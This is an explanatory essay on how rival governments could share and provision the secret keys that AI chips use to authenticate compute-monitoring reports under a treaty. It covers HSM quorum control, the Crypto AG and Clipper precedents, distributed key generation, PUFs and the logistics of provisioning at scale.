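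Switching off CKA_SIGN isn't enough by itself, because PKCS #11 lets users switch it back on unless the key is unmodifiable. If the MAC uses AES and the key can encrypt, an operator can also produce a tag by requesting the right encryptions and combining the results.

Variable tag lengths could also let an operator forge reports. PKCS #11 includes versions of some MACs in which the caller chooses how many bytes of the tag to compare. An operator could invent a report, ask the module to check a one-byte tag, and find the right byte in at most 256 tries. It could then find each remaining byte the same way, forging a full 16-byte tag in at most 4,096 checks. The governments can prevent this by using another attribute, CKA_ALLOWED_MECHANISMS, to restrict the key to a MAC with a fixed tag length.

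PKCS #11 also lets a key carry a start date and an end date, but under the standard these dates are for reference only. A government that wants a key to stop working after a certain date needs the module's firmware to enforce that date.

### Three cards out of five

Most HSMs protect sensitive operations with *quorum control*. In a typical design, the module generates an administrative secret, splits it among five smart cards with a scheme such as Shamir's, and erases the original. Each government takes one card and sets a PIN. To load a key, change a setting or install firmware, three of the five governments insert their cards and enter their PINs. The module rebuilds the secret, performs the operation and erases the secret.

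Routine checks don't need the cards. Checking a report with a verify-only key reveals only whether the report passes, so one government can submit one without the others. This is simpler than an MPC check that needs three governments online.

But quorum control is weaker than splitting the MAC key itself. While the module is running, it holds the whole key, and only its firmware enforces the three-card rule. An attacker who replaces the firmware or reads the memory doesn't need any cards. The governments can reduce this risk by storing the MAC keys encrypted and using the cards to unlock them each time the module starts, so that someone who steals the module while it is off can't use the keys.

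### One check, from report to verdict

Suppose government A receives a report and a tag from chip 4821.

1. A confirms that the report contains the random number it sent with its request, and posts the report and tag to a common log.
2. A sends both to the module with the chip's number.
3. The module finds the chip's key. Alternatively, it can store one master key and compute each chip's key from the master key and the chip's number. PKCS #11 allows the governments to attach a template to the master key, so that every key the module derives from it is verify-only.
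4. The module computes the tag, compares all 16 bytes and returns a verdict.
5. The module sends the verdict to all five governments.

In step 5, A could alter a verdict that it relays. To prevent this, the module could share a different symmetric key with each government and attach five tags to the verdict. This is the separate-keys arrangement, except that the module makes the five tags and the AI chip still sends only one.

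For the verdict to mean anything, the governments have to trust six things.

| What they trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Chip design | A hidden circuit leaks the key or accepts a special false tag |
| Firmware | Faulty or malicious code ignores the verify-only setting |
| Random numbers | Predictable numbers let an attacker guess keys or card shares |
| Update-signing key | Its holder installs firmware that exports the key |
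| Operator | Staff withhold reports or load the wrong settings |
| Building | The host cuts the power or attacks the module in private |

Random number generators have failed in practice, even in certified devices. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes how other researchers studied the generators in smart cards and broke 184 public keys from Taiwan's "Citizen Digital Certificates". The governments don't have to use the module's generator for the random numbers they send to chips, but the module needs it to split the administrative secret.

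### Public-key signatures inside the box

Governments that choose MACs to escape RSA and elliptic-curve signatures would still find them inside an HSM, which typically relies on them in several places:

- It accepts a firmware update only if the maker has signed it.
- It proves that it is a genuine product, and that a key can't leave it, with a certificate that traces back to the maker.
- Administrators who connect remotely often prove their identity with signatures.
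- If the module signs its verdicts so that outsiders can check them, those signatures are as vulnerable as the rest.

Firmware updates are the most serious case. A government that could forge the maker's signature could install firmware that outputs the MAC key, so the key would be no safer against a quantum computer than that signature. The governments could disable updates, but then nobody could fix a flaw. They could also require makers to use quantum-resistant signatures. Forged certificates are less dangerous if the governments examine the module in person, and the verdicts can rely on the five symmetric keys.

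### Why would a rival trust the box?

Governments have good reason to worry about who builds the module. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, was one of the world's leading sellers of encryption machines. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, jointly ran it from 1970 and rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought them. The company's employees didn't know who owned it. The BND sold its half to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA dissolved the company in 2018. Gizmodo reported that the machines produced output that looked random, but the encryption was weak enough for the agencies to break.

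Swiss neutrality did not protect Crypto AG's customers. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees intelligence, found that the Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company. The service later gained reliable access to the company's technical secrets with the Americans' consent. The delegation warned that Switzerland's neutral image could attract foreign agencies that want to use a Swiss company as cover for spying. A treaty's security module would face the same risk if it were kept in a neutral country or bought from one.

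The case involved reading messages rather than forging them, but a maker that can secretly weaken encryption could also weaken a MAC key and forge tags. DW notes that the Soviet Union and China, the potential customers most like a treaty rival, never bought the machines.

GPDel does believe that the Swiss authorities themselves never received weak machines, and says it mattered that they could examine and even influence the designs. Because it considers this possible only with suppliers who develop and build their devices in Switzerland, it concludes that the Swiss state cannot responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. If every treaty member followed that rule, no single module could satisfy more than one of them.

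### What certification covers

Buyers usually judge HSMs by FIPS 140-3, a standard that the US government publishes and whose testing programme it runs with Canada. It has four levels. In simplified form, their physical protections are:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering afterwards |
| 3 | A strong case, and circuits that erase keys when someone opens it |
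| 4 | A sensor layer that detects intrusion from any direction and erases keys, plus defences against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Level 4 is meant for places where an attacker can physically reach the device, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a state with unlimited access. Laboratories test modules against known attacks, with limited time and money. A host state could buy a dozen identical modules, practise on them for years, and attack the real one only when it had a method that worked. The testing also doesn't show that the maker is honest. A rival of the United States would have little reason to treat a certificate issued by the United States and Canada as neutral evidence.

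Tamper protection also makes it easier for a host state to block the checking, because drilling into a Level 4 module makes it erase its keys.

A high physical security rating doesn't protect a module against misuse of its permitted commands. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, at the University of Cambridge, showed how a dishonest insider could extract keys from IBM's 4758, whose hardware held the top rating under an earlier version of the standard. Without breaking the case, the insider gave the module a sequence of permitted commands, then used a cheap circuit board to search for the keys. IBM fixed the flaw, which lay in how the commands combined. A verify-only setting could fail in the same way.

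In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, from the French security company Ledger, attacked a hardware security module of a kind that banks and cloud companies use. They could take control of it remotely without logging in and read out all its secrets. An error in how the module checked the signature on its firmware also let them install a hidden backdoor that survived later updates. If a treaty's module had flaws like these, neither three cards nor a verify-only setting would protect the key. The researchers reported the flaws they found, which an intelligence service would not do.

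### Modules from rival suppliers

If the governments can't all trust any one supplier, they could use several and give each supplier's device only a share of the key. Mavroudis and colleagues built a prototype called Myst on this principle, a circuit board with 120 smart cards in 40 groups of three. The cards in each group come from different manufacturers and share one private key, which stays secret unless all three are compromised and work together.

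To create a key, each card picks a secret number. The private key is the sum of the three numbers, and no card ever sees it. Every card publishes a hash of its number's public counterpart before any card reveals the counterpart itself. The same precaution stops the last custodian from cheating in a joint check. To decrypt a message, each card does its part of the calculation with its own number, and an outside computer adds the results.

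With all 40 groups working, the board performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. Splitting the work among more cards added less than 1% to the time for either operation. If each manufacturer independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1%. The assumption of independence fails if two manufacturers answer to the same government or buy from the same factory.

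Myst doesn't solve the treaty problem as it stands, for four reasons:

- **It doesn't compute MACs.** It performs elliptic-curve decryption and signing, where partial results simply add up. Standard MACs don't split this way, so the cards would have to run one of the slower MPC protocols.
- **It relies on signatures.** The cards sign their messages to one another with certificates, which a quantum computer could forge.
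- **One supplier can stop it.** Every group needs all three cards, and every group uses the same three manufacturers. A threshold such as 2 of 3 would fix this, at the price of letting two suppliers collude.
- **It assumes an honest operator.** Somebody has to choose the cards and load sound software. In a company that is the owner, but rival governments have no such person.

The arithmetic MAC would suit the cards better because its partial results can be added together, but it would still take work to implement. Mavroudis and colleagues found that smart cards supported large-number arithmetic so poorly that they had to multiply using the cards' RSA circuitry, which can square numbers, and the identity *ab* = ((*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*²)/2.

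### How arms inspectors handle shared equipment

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, and the host refuses to reveal the warhead's design. The measuring device must therefore convince the inspector without leaking secrets, and each side wants to be the last to examine it in private. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose this procedure from Los Alamos National Laboratory:

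1. Both sides design the device together.
2. The host examines several copies and satisfies itself that they are safe to use.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home. Both sides seal the spares.
4. The inspector takes the other copy apart at home.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy in the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

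The host doesn't know in advance which copies the inspector will take apart. Suppose it builds ten copies of an HSM, and the inspector uses one and dismantles two. A host that tampers with all ten is certain to be caught, if the inspector can recognise tampering. Its best plan is to tamper with three, which gives a 17.5% chance that the inspector uses a bad copy and dismantles two good ones. Dismantling more copies reduces this chance, but a host that tampers with just one still has a 10% chance that the inspector picks it for use.

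The procedure would have to take place before the keys go in, and afterwards the module would need guards or joint seals. MacArthur and colleagues also want neither side to contribute a "black box", meaning any part that the other side doesn't fully understand. Commercial HSMs would fail this requirement because their firmware is secret and they have dozens of unneeded functions. A module built only to check one type of MAC would come much closer to meeting it. MacArthur and colleagues' principle that a device should hold no secrets when it is off fits a module that needs three cards to unlock its keys at each start.

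The paper acknowledges that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities are poorly understood. The paper also assumes both sides are committed to the treaty, whereas a shared MAC module has to withstand a member that wants to cheat.

Taking a module apart only helps if the inspector can understand what is inside. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), by engineers from Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, identifies processors as probably the hardest part of treaty equipment to verify. The inspector has to confirm that the design does what it should and nothing else, that manufacturing added nothing, that the finished device matches the design, and that nobody changes it in use. Baker and colleagues list part of this, checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design, as an open research problem.

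Some warhead researchers avoid modern chips. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a proposal to use 1980s computers, whose parts are larger and simpler to examine, and presents its own design without digital electronics. A MAC check needs digital logic, but an old processor could probably run a few checks a second, enough to test a random sample of reports.

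A MAC module is easier to test than a warhead detector. MacArthur and colleagues couldn't see how to put a known test source into the detector without the host knowing which one it was. To test a MAC module, each government could invent some chips, load their keys alongside the real ones, and submit a mixture of valid and invalid tags. If the module gave a wrong verdict once in a thousand checks, 3,200 such tests would have a 96% chance of catching at least one error. But they would almost certainly miss a module that misbehaves only when a report contains a secret trigger.

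### Processors that each side trusts alone

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that records hashes of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, without needing a chip that everyone trusts. The host wants to be sure that only hashes reach the foreign verifier, and the verifier wants to be sure that the hashes are right. Each side installs a processor that it trusts. Glass splitters, which contain no electronics, copy the light in the cables, so each side's processor gets a copy of what the other's receives and sends. The host can recompute every hash and confirm that the verifier gets nothing else.

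The device also needs random numbers that neither side can predict or control. Each side picks a number and commits to it with a hash, as Myst's cards do, and the device combines the two numbers. Treaty governments could use the same method to choose the random numbers they send to AI chips.

Cankaya writes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that the team has tested the design only in simulation. He expects the parts to cost less than the engineers' time. He also quotes a review which found that three decades of work on nuclear verification had produced "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics.

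The method works for hashes because both sides can compute them without a secret. It can't directly check a MAC verdict, because that requires the key. Judging from the design, though, splitters could guard against leaks. If every cable to a sealed MAC module passed through them, all the governments could confirm that only logged reports went in and only verdicts came out.

A malicious module could still leak the key through its verdicts or their timing. For example, it could reveal a 128-bit key by accepting or rejecting 128 nonsense reports, one for each bit, but the other governments would notice that it had accepted dozens of them. To prevent leaks through timing, the governments could release the verdicts in batches at fixed times. Radio signals or a stolen module would need other defences.

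### One module, one each, or one share each

The governments could use a single module, give each government a module with a copy of the key, or give each government a module with one share of the key and have the modules run an MPC protocol. The results of the four tests below assume five governments and a 3-of-5 rule for the shares.

| Test | One shared module | A full key in each state's module | A share in each state's module |
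|---|---|---|---|
| No government forges alone | Passes unless its maker or host breaks in | Fails if any state breaks into its own module | Passes, because one broken module yields one share |
| No government blocks alone | Fails, because the host can unplug it | Passes | Passes |
| Honest governments agree | Passes if verdicts arrive intact | Passes if every module works correctly | Passes among those that take part |
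| Outsiders can be convinced | Only if they trust the module | Only if they trust that nobody has broken into any module | Only if they trust that no three states have combined their shares |

Giving each state a full key creates the highest risk of forgery, because each copy gives an attacker another chance. If each module has a 10% chance of leaking its contents over the life of the treaty, the chance that somebody can forge is 10% with one shared module, 41% with five full copies, and 0.9% with five shares under a 3-of-5 rule. These percentages are illustrative, and they understate the risk of full copies, since a state that wants to forge would work hard on the module in its own building.

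If each state had its own key, its module would hold only that key, and the state would gain nothing by breaking into it. The module might help the state convince others, if they believed that the module couldn't make tags, but they would have to trust a device held by the accuser.

Modules also make it harder for three governments to pool their shares in secret, which MPC alone can't prevent. If the modules won't release the shares, each of the three must break into its own module before they can rebuild the key.

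PKCS #11 has no standard command for one module's part of a split AES computation. Some makers let customers load their own code into a module, so the governments could write the missing steps, but the rivals would then have more firmware to inspect. The arithmetic MAC would need the least new code, but a module with little memory would have to encrypt its one-time numbers and store them outside.

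## Who creates the key, and how does it enter the chip without anyone keeping a copy?

Every way of sharing custody depends on *provisioning*, the step in which someone creates a key and places it in a chip. If the chip maker, its factory or its government keeps a copy of the whole key, whoever holds that copy can forge any report, even if five governments have divided the key among themselves.

Mobile phones already have this weakness, because each SIM card contains a 128-bit secret key and the phone network keeps a copy (The Register, 2015). Somebody therefore has to store a copy of every key until an operator buys the card (Sophos, *How the great SIM heist could have been avoided*, 2015). In February 2015 the news site The Intercept reported that the American and British signals-intelligence agencies, the NSA and GCHQ, had broken into the SIM maker Gemalto in 2010 and 2011 and stolen keys.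 Gemalto confirmed attacks that the two agencies may have carried out, but denied any "massive theft" (*SIM maker Gemalto confirms possible spy attacks*, 2015). A maker's store of keys is an obvious target because one break-in could expose many cards.

### A programming session for the Clipper chip

The closest precedent for splitting such a copy is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls with a strong cipher from the NSA, but let the government decrypt a call when it had legal authority for a wiretap. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and the government split a copy between two "escrow agents", the standards agency NIST and a division of the Treasury.

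Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe how this worked in mid-1994. Smid managed the programme at NIST, and Denning had reviewed it as an outside expert. A session ran as follows:

1. Each agency used a smart card and a PC to generate two random values, a "seed" and a "key number", and sealed the disks in numbered, tamper-detecting packages.
2. Officers from both agencies took the disks to a secure room. If one officer had to step out, everyone left, and reopening the room took officers from both agencies.
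3. The officers loaded the seeds into a workstation and typed arbitrary characters. From these inputs the workstation computed two random values for each chip. One became the chip's key and the other became the first component. The XOR of the two was the second component.
4. A programming device wrote the key and a serial number into the chip, at a rate of about 120 chips an hour.
5. The workstation encrypted both components under a key made from the two agencies' key numbers. It wrote each component to four floppy disks.
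6. The officers ran a program to erase the keys from the workstation and locked its hard disks in a safe. They took the floppies back to their own agencies, whose safes needed two people to open.

Neither agency could read even its own component without the other's key number. For a wiretap, officers from both agencies would carry their disks to a "decrypt processor", a PC with a special circuit board, which recombined the components into the chip's key. When the court order expired, the police had to erase the key and confirm this to both agencies.

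NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) put the cost of the escrow facilities at $14 million to set up and about $16 million a year to run. *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft, 1994) states that the agencies held the components for 17,000 chips by March 1994. At 120 chips an hour, one machine could have programmed that many chips in about 140 hours, so most of the money presumably went on secure buildings, staff and equipment.

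### Weak points that a rival would notice

These precautions protected copies of a key that one workstation had already held in full. The seeds and the typed characters determined every key in the session, so a hidden program that recorded those few inputs could have let its author recompute all the keys later, even if the disks were erased afterwards. Staff wiped the workstation's hard disk before its first use and installed software from sealed packages. That is reasonable when everyone in the room works for the same government, but rival governments would each suspect the other of having supplied the packages.

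Both custodians, NIST and the Treasury, also answered to one government. Splitting the key between them guarded against a corrupt official or a burglary, but a president could have given orders to both. The government was considering custodians outside the cabinet departments. At the NIST workshop in June 1994, Denning examined cases in which one country investigates someone in a second country while a third holds the key, and concluded that they would need international agreements.

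Nobody could change a chip's key after programming. NIST told the Senate that if re-keying were possible, users might replace the key and lock out the police, so the only remedy for a chip whose escrowed key had been released was new hardware. A treaty has the same conflict, because a host state that could change a chip's key could end the checking, yet governments need some way to replace a stolen key. One option is for the chip to accept a new key only when several governments approve it, using secrets they already share with the chip.

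### Why Clipper failed

*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recalls that critics asked why criminals would use encryption that the government had promised it could read, how the government would protect its key database, and why anyone should trust a secret cipher. Industry saw no reason to buy special chips when software encryption was becoming fast enough.

In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, also found a flaw in how the chips protected the data field that each one sent so the police could recover the key for that call. The field had only a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try random fields until the receiving chip accepted one, which took about 65,000 attempts, and then communicate in a way that the police couldn't decrypt. Denning and Smid estimated that this would take 42 minutes, too long for a phone call but feasible for email, and said that production cards would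 lock after too many bad fields. Shortening the tags on chip reports to save space would allow the same attack.

AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the chip, a phone encryptor that cost over $1,000. The government was the encryptor's only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to the Flickr photo caption *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. The scheme was defunct by 1996. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* attributes its end to free encryption programs such as PGP, while *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the deciding factor was industry's warning that key escrow would hold back the American technology sector abroad.

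A treaty would remove some of these problems, because a host state that switched to unmonitored chips would be violating it. But foreign trust would become a bigger problem. NIST expected the most likely government buyers abroad to be countries that "do not perceive the United States as a primary threat", while a treaty between rivals has to work for countries that do.

### Each state loads its own random value

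The designs below are inferences from how their components work, since nobody appears to have used them to share the keys of AI chips.

The governments don't need the workstation if the chip combines their values. Each government uses its own equipment to generate a random string for every chip, then loads it through its own device. The chip XORs the five strings to make its key. It could combine the members' numbers in a similar way to set up a key for a state that joins late.

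The result is a 5-of-5 XOR split created without a dealer. For a 3-of-5 rule, the governments can use the MAC that combines ten ordinary keys, each known to a different trio. One member of each trio creates its key, loads it into the chip and gives copies to the other two. If the governments share the work equally, each creates two keys. Any two colluding governments lack the key held by the other three, and neither of them took part in creating it.

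Governments can also create Shamir shares of a single key without a dealer, a method called *distributed key generation*. Each government splits its own random number into shares, one for each government, and each government adds up the shares it receives. In a toy version with a 2-of-3 rule, each government hides its number in a random straight line, and all arithmetic wraps around at 17.

| Line | Value for government 1 | Value for government 2 | Value for government 3 |
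|---|---|---|---|
| Government 1: 4 + 3*x* | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Government 2: 9 + 5*x* | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Government 3: 2 + 6*x* | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| Sum, which is the final share | 12 | 9 | 6 |

The governments load 4, 9 and 2 into the chip, which adds them to get the key, 15. No government sees the key, but any two can recover it from their final shares. For example, governments 1 and 2 hold shares of 12 and 9, so they compute 2 × 12 − 9 = 15.

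A government could sabotage this by loading 5 into the chip while sharing out 4. The chip's key would then be 16, and every genuine report would fail. The governments can catch this before the chip ships by having it tag a test message and checking the tag together. If the check fails, they discard the key, reveal all their lines, and compare the numbers they shared out with the hashes the chip published when it received the loaded numbers. The saboteur's number won't match its hash.

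Several parties could still learn the key:

- **The factory**, if the strings pass unencrypted through its test equipment. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, takes this risk seriously. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* treats both the chip factory and the company that packages and tests the chips as untrusted with secrets.
- **A government that loads its string later**, if the chip lets it read the earlier ones. The chip should lock each storage slot against reading as soon as a government has filled it.
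- **The chip's designer**, if a hidden circuit stores or leaks the result, or ignores the strings and uses a key that the designer already knows.

A government can keep the factory from reading its string by encrypting it to the chip with a quantum-resistant key exchange. Normally it would need a certificate to show that it was talking to the real chip rather than to a device in between. Its staff can do without the certificate by plugging their own cable into the chip.

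Injection also lets each government hold up chip sales by refusing to take part. The treaty could let the others go ahead after a deadline, counting the missing string as zero. The key would remain secret as long as at least one participating government was honest and kept its string private.

### Letting the chip create the key

Loading five strings requires five sets of equipment at the factory. The chip could instead draw a random key, split it into five shares, and send each government one encrypted share. Creating secrets inside a chip has precedent. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, a chip randomly generates a new root secret when it changes owner.

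At the 1994 workshop, Silvio Micali, a cryptographer at MIT, proposed something similar to replace Clipper. Users would create their own keys and give pieces to trustees, who could check their pieces without learning the key. The number of trustees could vary, and a rule such as requiring any 3 of 5 pieces would let the scheme survive the loss of a trustee. Micali's example used square roots in arithmetic that wraps around at the product of two primes.

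Suppose a user works modulo 77 (7 × 11) and picks the secret pieces 3 and 5. Their squares are 9 and 25, and the public key is 71, the remainder when 9 × 25 = 225 is divided by 77. The private key is 3 × 5 = 15, because 15² is also 225. The first trustee receives 71, 9, 25 and the piece 3. It checks that 9 × 25 gives 71 and that 3² is 9. In practice a much larger number would replace 77, and the trustee couldn't work out the other piece because finding square roots would be as hard as factoring that number. A quantum computer could factor it, so a treaty would need the hash-based checks used in newer sharing schemes.

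Users in Micali's scheme knew their own keys. In a treaty the user is the host state, which must never learn the key, so the chip has to act as the dealer. The designer could build the chip to compute its "random" key by encrypting its serial number with a secret the designer knows. The key would pass any statistical test of randomness and the custodians would receive valid shares, but the designer could recompute any chip's key from its serial number.

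The governments can prevent this by mixing in their own randomness and spot-checking the result:

1. The chip draws 100 random numbers and publishes a hash of each.
2. Each government sends the chip 100 random strings, encrypted.
3. The chip makes 100 keys, each the XOR of one of its own numbers and one string from each government. It sends out shares of all of them.
4. The governments jointly pick 99 keys at random. The chip reveals its number for each, the governments reveal their strings, and everyone checks that the shares match.
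5. The chip uses the remaining key.

A chip that had substituted one preset key would escape detection once in 100 attempts. A maker that rigged ten chips this way would have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of escaping detection on all of them. The same check would suit a chip that discloses its own expired keys under TESLA, where a designer who could predict the final key could compute the whole chain.

### Keys from variations in the silicon

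A *physical unclonable function* (PUF) derives a key from accidental differences between chips. In the most common kind, each cell of a small memory settles to 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on tiny variations between its transistors. The pattern differs from chip to chip but stays mostly the same on each one. The factory can't choose the pattern, and the key isn't kept in permanent storage, where a thief could read it while the chip is off.

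A few cells change between readings, so the chip needs error correction. Suppose the key is 10 and the chip encodes each bit three times, as 111 000. At *enrolment*, the first reading, the six memory cells read 011 101. The chip XORs the two strings and stores the result, 100 101, as "helper data". Later one cell flips and the reading is 010 101. XORing this with the helper data gives 110 000, and a majority vote in each group recovers 10. The helper data can be public because, if the cells are evenly random, each key bit is still as likely to be 0 as 1 to someone who has seen it.

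A symmetric key has to leave the chip in some form at enrolment so that others can check the chip's tags. If the factory reads the PUF pattern to make the custodians' shares, it has a full copy of the key, as Gemalto did. If the chip splits the key internally and exports only encrypted shares, the factory does not see the key, but the designer could still have rigged the circuit. A fake PUF could compute its pattern from the serial number and flip a few bits each time to imitate noise.

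PUFs seem more useful for storing keys than for creating them. The governments would load their strings, and the chip would keep them encrypted under a PUF key that never leaves it. The host state would then find only encrypted data in the chip's permanent memory, though it might still read the PUF with enough effort. In 2013 researchers in Berlin copied the start-up pattern of one chip's memory onto another by modifying the second chip's circuits.

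### Finding a chip that leaks

Loading keys securely doesn't help if the chip later leaks them. Baker and colleagues name secure key generation as a challenge when neither the designer nor the manufacturer is trusted. They suggest taking a random sample of chips, stripping them layer by layer, photographing each layer under an electron microscope, and comparing the images with the published design. Inspectors would also have to show that the design contains no backdoor. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by examining only the part that handles keys, or by stripping many copies at once, each to a different depth.

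The size of the sample depends on how many chips are bad. If every chip has the same backdoor, one is enough, provided the inspectors can recognise it. If 1% are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% are bad, or 1,000 in a million, the same chance requires a sample of 3,000. Stripping destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues cite for NVIDIA's H100, the larger sample would cost $90 million.

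Inspectors can also test what a chip sends. A chip needs only 128 spare bits to leak a 128-bit key, and it could hide them in any field that it fills freely, such as a random number. Most MACs are deterministic, so the same key and report always give the same tag. The governments could therefore take a sample of chips out of service, reveal their keys, and check that they can predict every bit of every report. This test could still miss timing leaks and secret triggers, as it could with a security module.

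Computer industry specifications leave much of this open. Caliptra is an open design for a security block inside data-centre chips, and AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA have contributed to it. CHIPS Alliance (2025), which maintains the specification, released version 2.0 in July 2025. This version lists malicious manufacturing as a threat to the secret seed from which each chip derives its identity. As a defence, Caliptra disguises the seed with a key built into the chip design, but anyone with the full design presumably knows that key. The specification describes security during manufacturing as "critical" but leaves it out of scope, along with attacks that open the chip's package.

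### Chips already sold

Chips now in data centres received their secrets before any treaty existed. AT&T faced a smaller version of this problem in 1993, when it had already announced a phone encryptor without a government key. It recalled those units and sold a Clipper model instead. Recalling AI chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

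The cheaper way is to add new keys to old chips. NVIDIA's recent GPUs already have a private key, so a chip could use it to sign a quantum-resistant key exchange with each government, then receive the governments' strings over the encrypted links. The signature only has to resist forgery on the day of the exchange. A quantum computer built ten years later couldn't alter the completed exchange, and it couldn't decrypt the recorded traffic because the key exchange is quantum-resistant. Governments could therefore use elliptic-curve signatures to set up symmetric keys that stay secure after quantum computers can forge those signatures, if they complete the exchange before then.

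This method still relies on the maker. If the maker kept a copy of the chip's private key, it could pose as the chip, collect the governments' strings and pass them on. Inspectors who connected to each chip in person would prevent that. The maker would also have to write and sign the new firmware, and could build in a way to extract the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be possible to transfer the power to approve firmware from the maker to a chosen verifier.

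Some newer designs allow secrets to be added later. Caliptra's seed goes in at the factory, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* allows a separate value, "field entropy", to be written into one-time fuses when the chip is already in its production state. Keys derived from both values would stay secret even if the maker had kept the seed. CHIPS Alliance's list of fuses gives the field entropy as 256 bits, enough for one combined key but not for five separate 128-bit keys. The chip's owner, in the host state, would normally program these fuses, so foreign inspectors would have to do it instead.

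### Provisioning a million chips

At Clipper's rate of 120 chips an hour, one machine would take 8,333 hours to program a million chips, or just over four years of ordinary working days. Five machines in one room would finish in about ten months. If each of five governments kept two officers in the room the whole time, the officers would work about 16,700 hours in total, or eight full-time years. Clipper needed fewer people because it had two custodians and required at least one officer from each.

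Modern equipment should be much faster. Each government's strings for a million chips take up 16 megabytes, and loading 16 bytes into a chip takes a fraction of a second. The factory already connects every chip to test equipment, so this step might add little production time. Crypto Museum gives Clipper's initial price as $16 blank and $26 programmed. At that $10 difference, programming a million chips would cost $10 million in 1990s dollars, compared with about $30 billion for the chips themselves at the H100's price.

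Access to the site would be harder to arrange than the programming. Clipper's escrow officers all had American security clearances and worked in a room built for classified material. Rival governments would need to admit one another's staff to a commercial factory, probably in a place that some of them consider hostile. Because the chip does the combining, the governments' staff needn't share a room. Chips could pass through five booths, each with one government's staff and equipment, or go to five sites on the way to the customer. They would have to be sealed for every transfer, and a chip that skipped a booth or site would fail the joint test at the end.

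For chips already installed, inspectors would have to travel to the data centres. If a team of two could connect to 100 chips a day, a million chips would take 10,000 team-days, or about 40 teams working for a year. If each of the five governments sent its own teams, they would need 200 teams and 400 people. They could reduce this by sending mixed teams that carry sealed loading devices from all five, but each government would then have to trust that its rivals could not tamper with its device on the way.

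## What would the arrangement cost, and what must keep working?

Governments load keys into a chip once but must check its reports for as long as the treaty lasts. The schemes differ mainly in how often the governments have to act together. The table assumes five governments and a 3-of-5 rule wherever custodians split a key.

| Scheme | Custodians at work | Links between capitals | Software to agree on | Clocks | Common log |
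|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | None for a state's own check, three for a joint verdict | To post verdicts | Report format and MAC | Loose | Verdicts |
| Split daily keys | Three, once after each deadline | To publish shares | Also the method of splitting | Must agree on the deadline | Every report, before the deadline |
| Keys that the chip discloses (TESLA) | None | To compare logs | Also the disclosure schedule | A limit on each chip's clock error | Every report, if outsiders are to believe it |
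| MPC | Three, throughout every check | Private, and up for every batch | The same protocol in every capital | Loose | Reports awaiting a check |
| One shared HSM | Three cards at each start and for maintenance | To the module's site | Firmware that all accept | Loose | Every request and verdict |

In every scheme, the governments also need one shared list of acceptable firmware measurements. When a chip maker releases an update, all five governments have to change the list at the same time, or a genuine report will pass in one country and fail in another. With MPC, the custodians' programs also exchange messages during each calculation, so the governments, each with its own security review, would have to upgrade those programs together or run the old and new versions side by side.

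Random breakdowns matter little under a threshold rule. If each government's equipment works 99% of the time and the failures are unrelated, a rule that needs any three of the five governments would stop the checking for about five minutes a year. A rule that needs all five would stop it for about 18 days.

The treaty also needs a rule for missing reports. If a million chips report once a day and the network loses one report in a thousand, about 1,000 chips will miss a report on any given day. An alarm that sounds only after a chip misses three days in a row would go off falsely about once in three years, provided the losses are independent. However, it would also give a smuggler three days to move a chip. Losses often won't be independent, since one broken cable can cut off a whole data centre. The host would need a way to declare an outage, and the other governments would need a right to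 visit if it lasted.

If 3% of the chips break each year, about 80 a day will stop reporting, and somebody has to confirm that each one is broken rather than running somewhere else.

### The internet's root key

The best-documented shared key ceremony is for the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Signatures protect many DNS records against tampering, and trust in the signing keys depends on one key at the top, the root key-signing key. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), whose work is known as IANA.

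The key sits in HSMs at two sites, one in El Segundo, California, and the other in Culpeper, Virginia. The rules in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) give the power to activate a module to any three of seven "crypto officers". None of the seven may have ties to ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that publishes the root zone. A ceremony runs roughly like this:

1. A staff member who acts as administrator enters the safe room with a witness.
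2. The administrator's guard key and an officer's own key together open the safe-deposit box with that officer's credentials, a two-key rule set out in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024).
3. Three officers insert their cards in the module, one at a time.
4. The module signs the next batch of keys.
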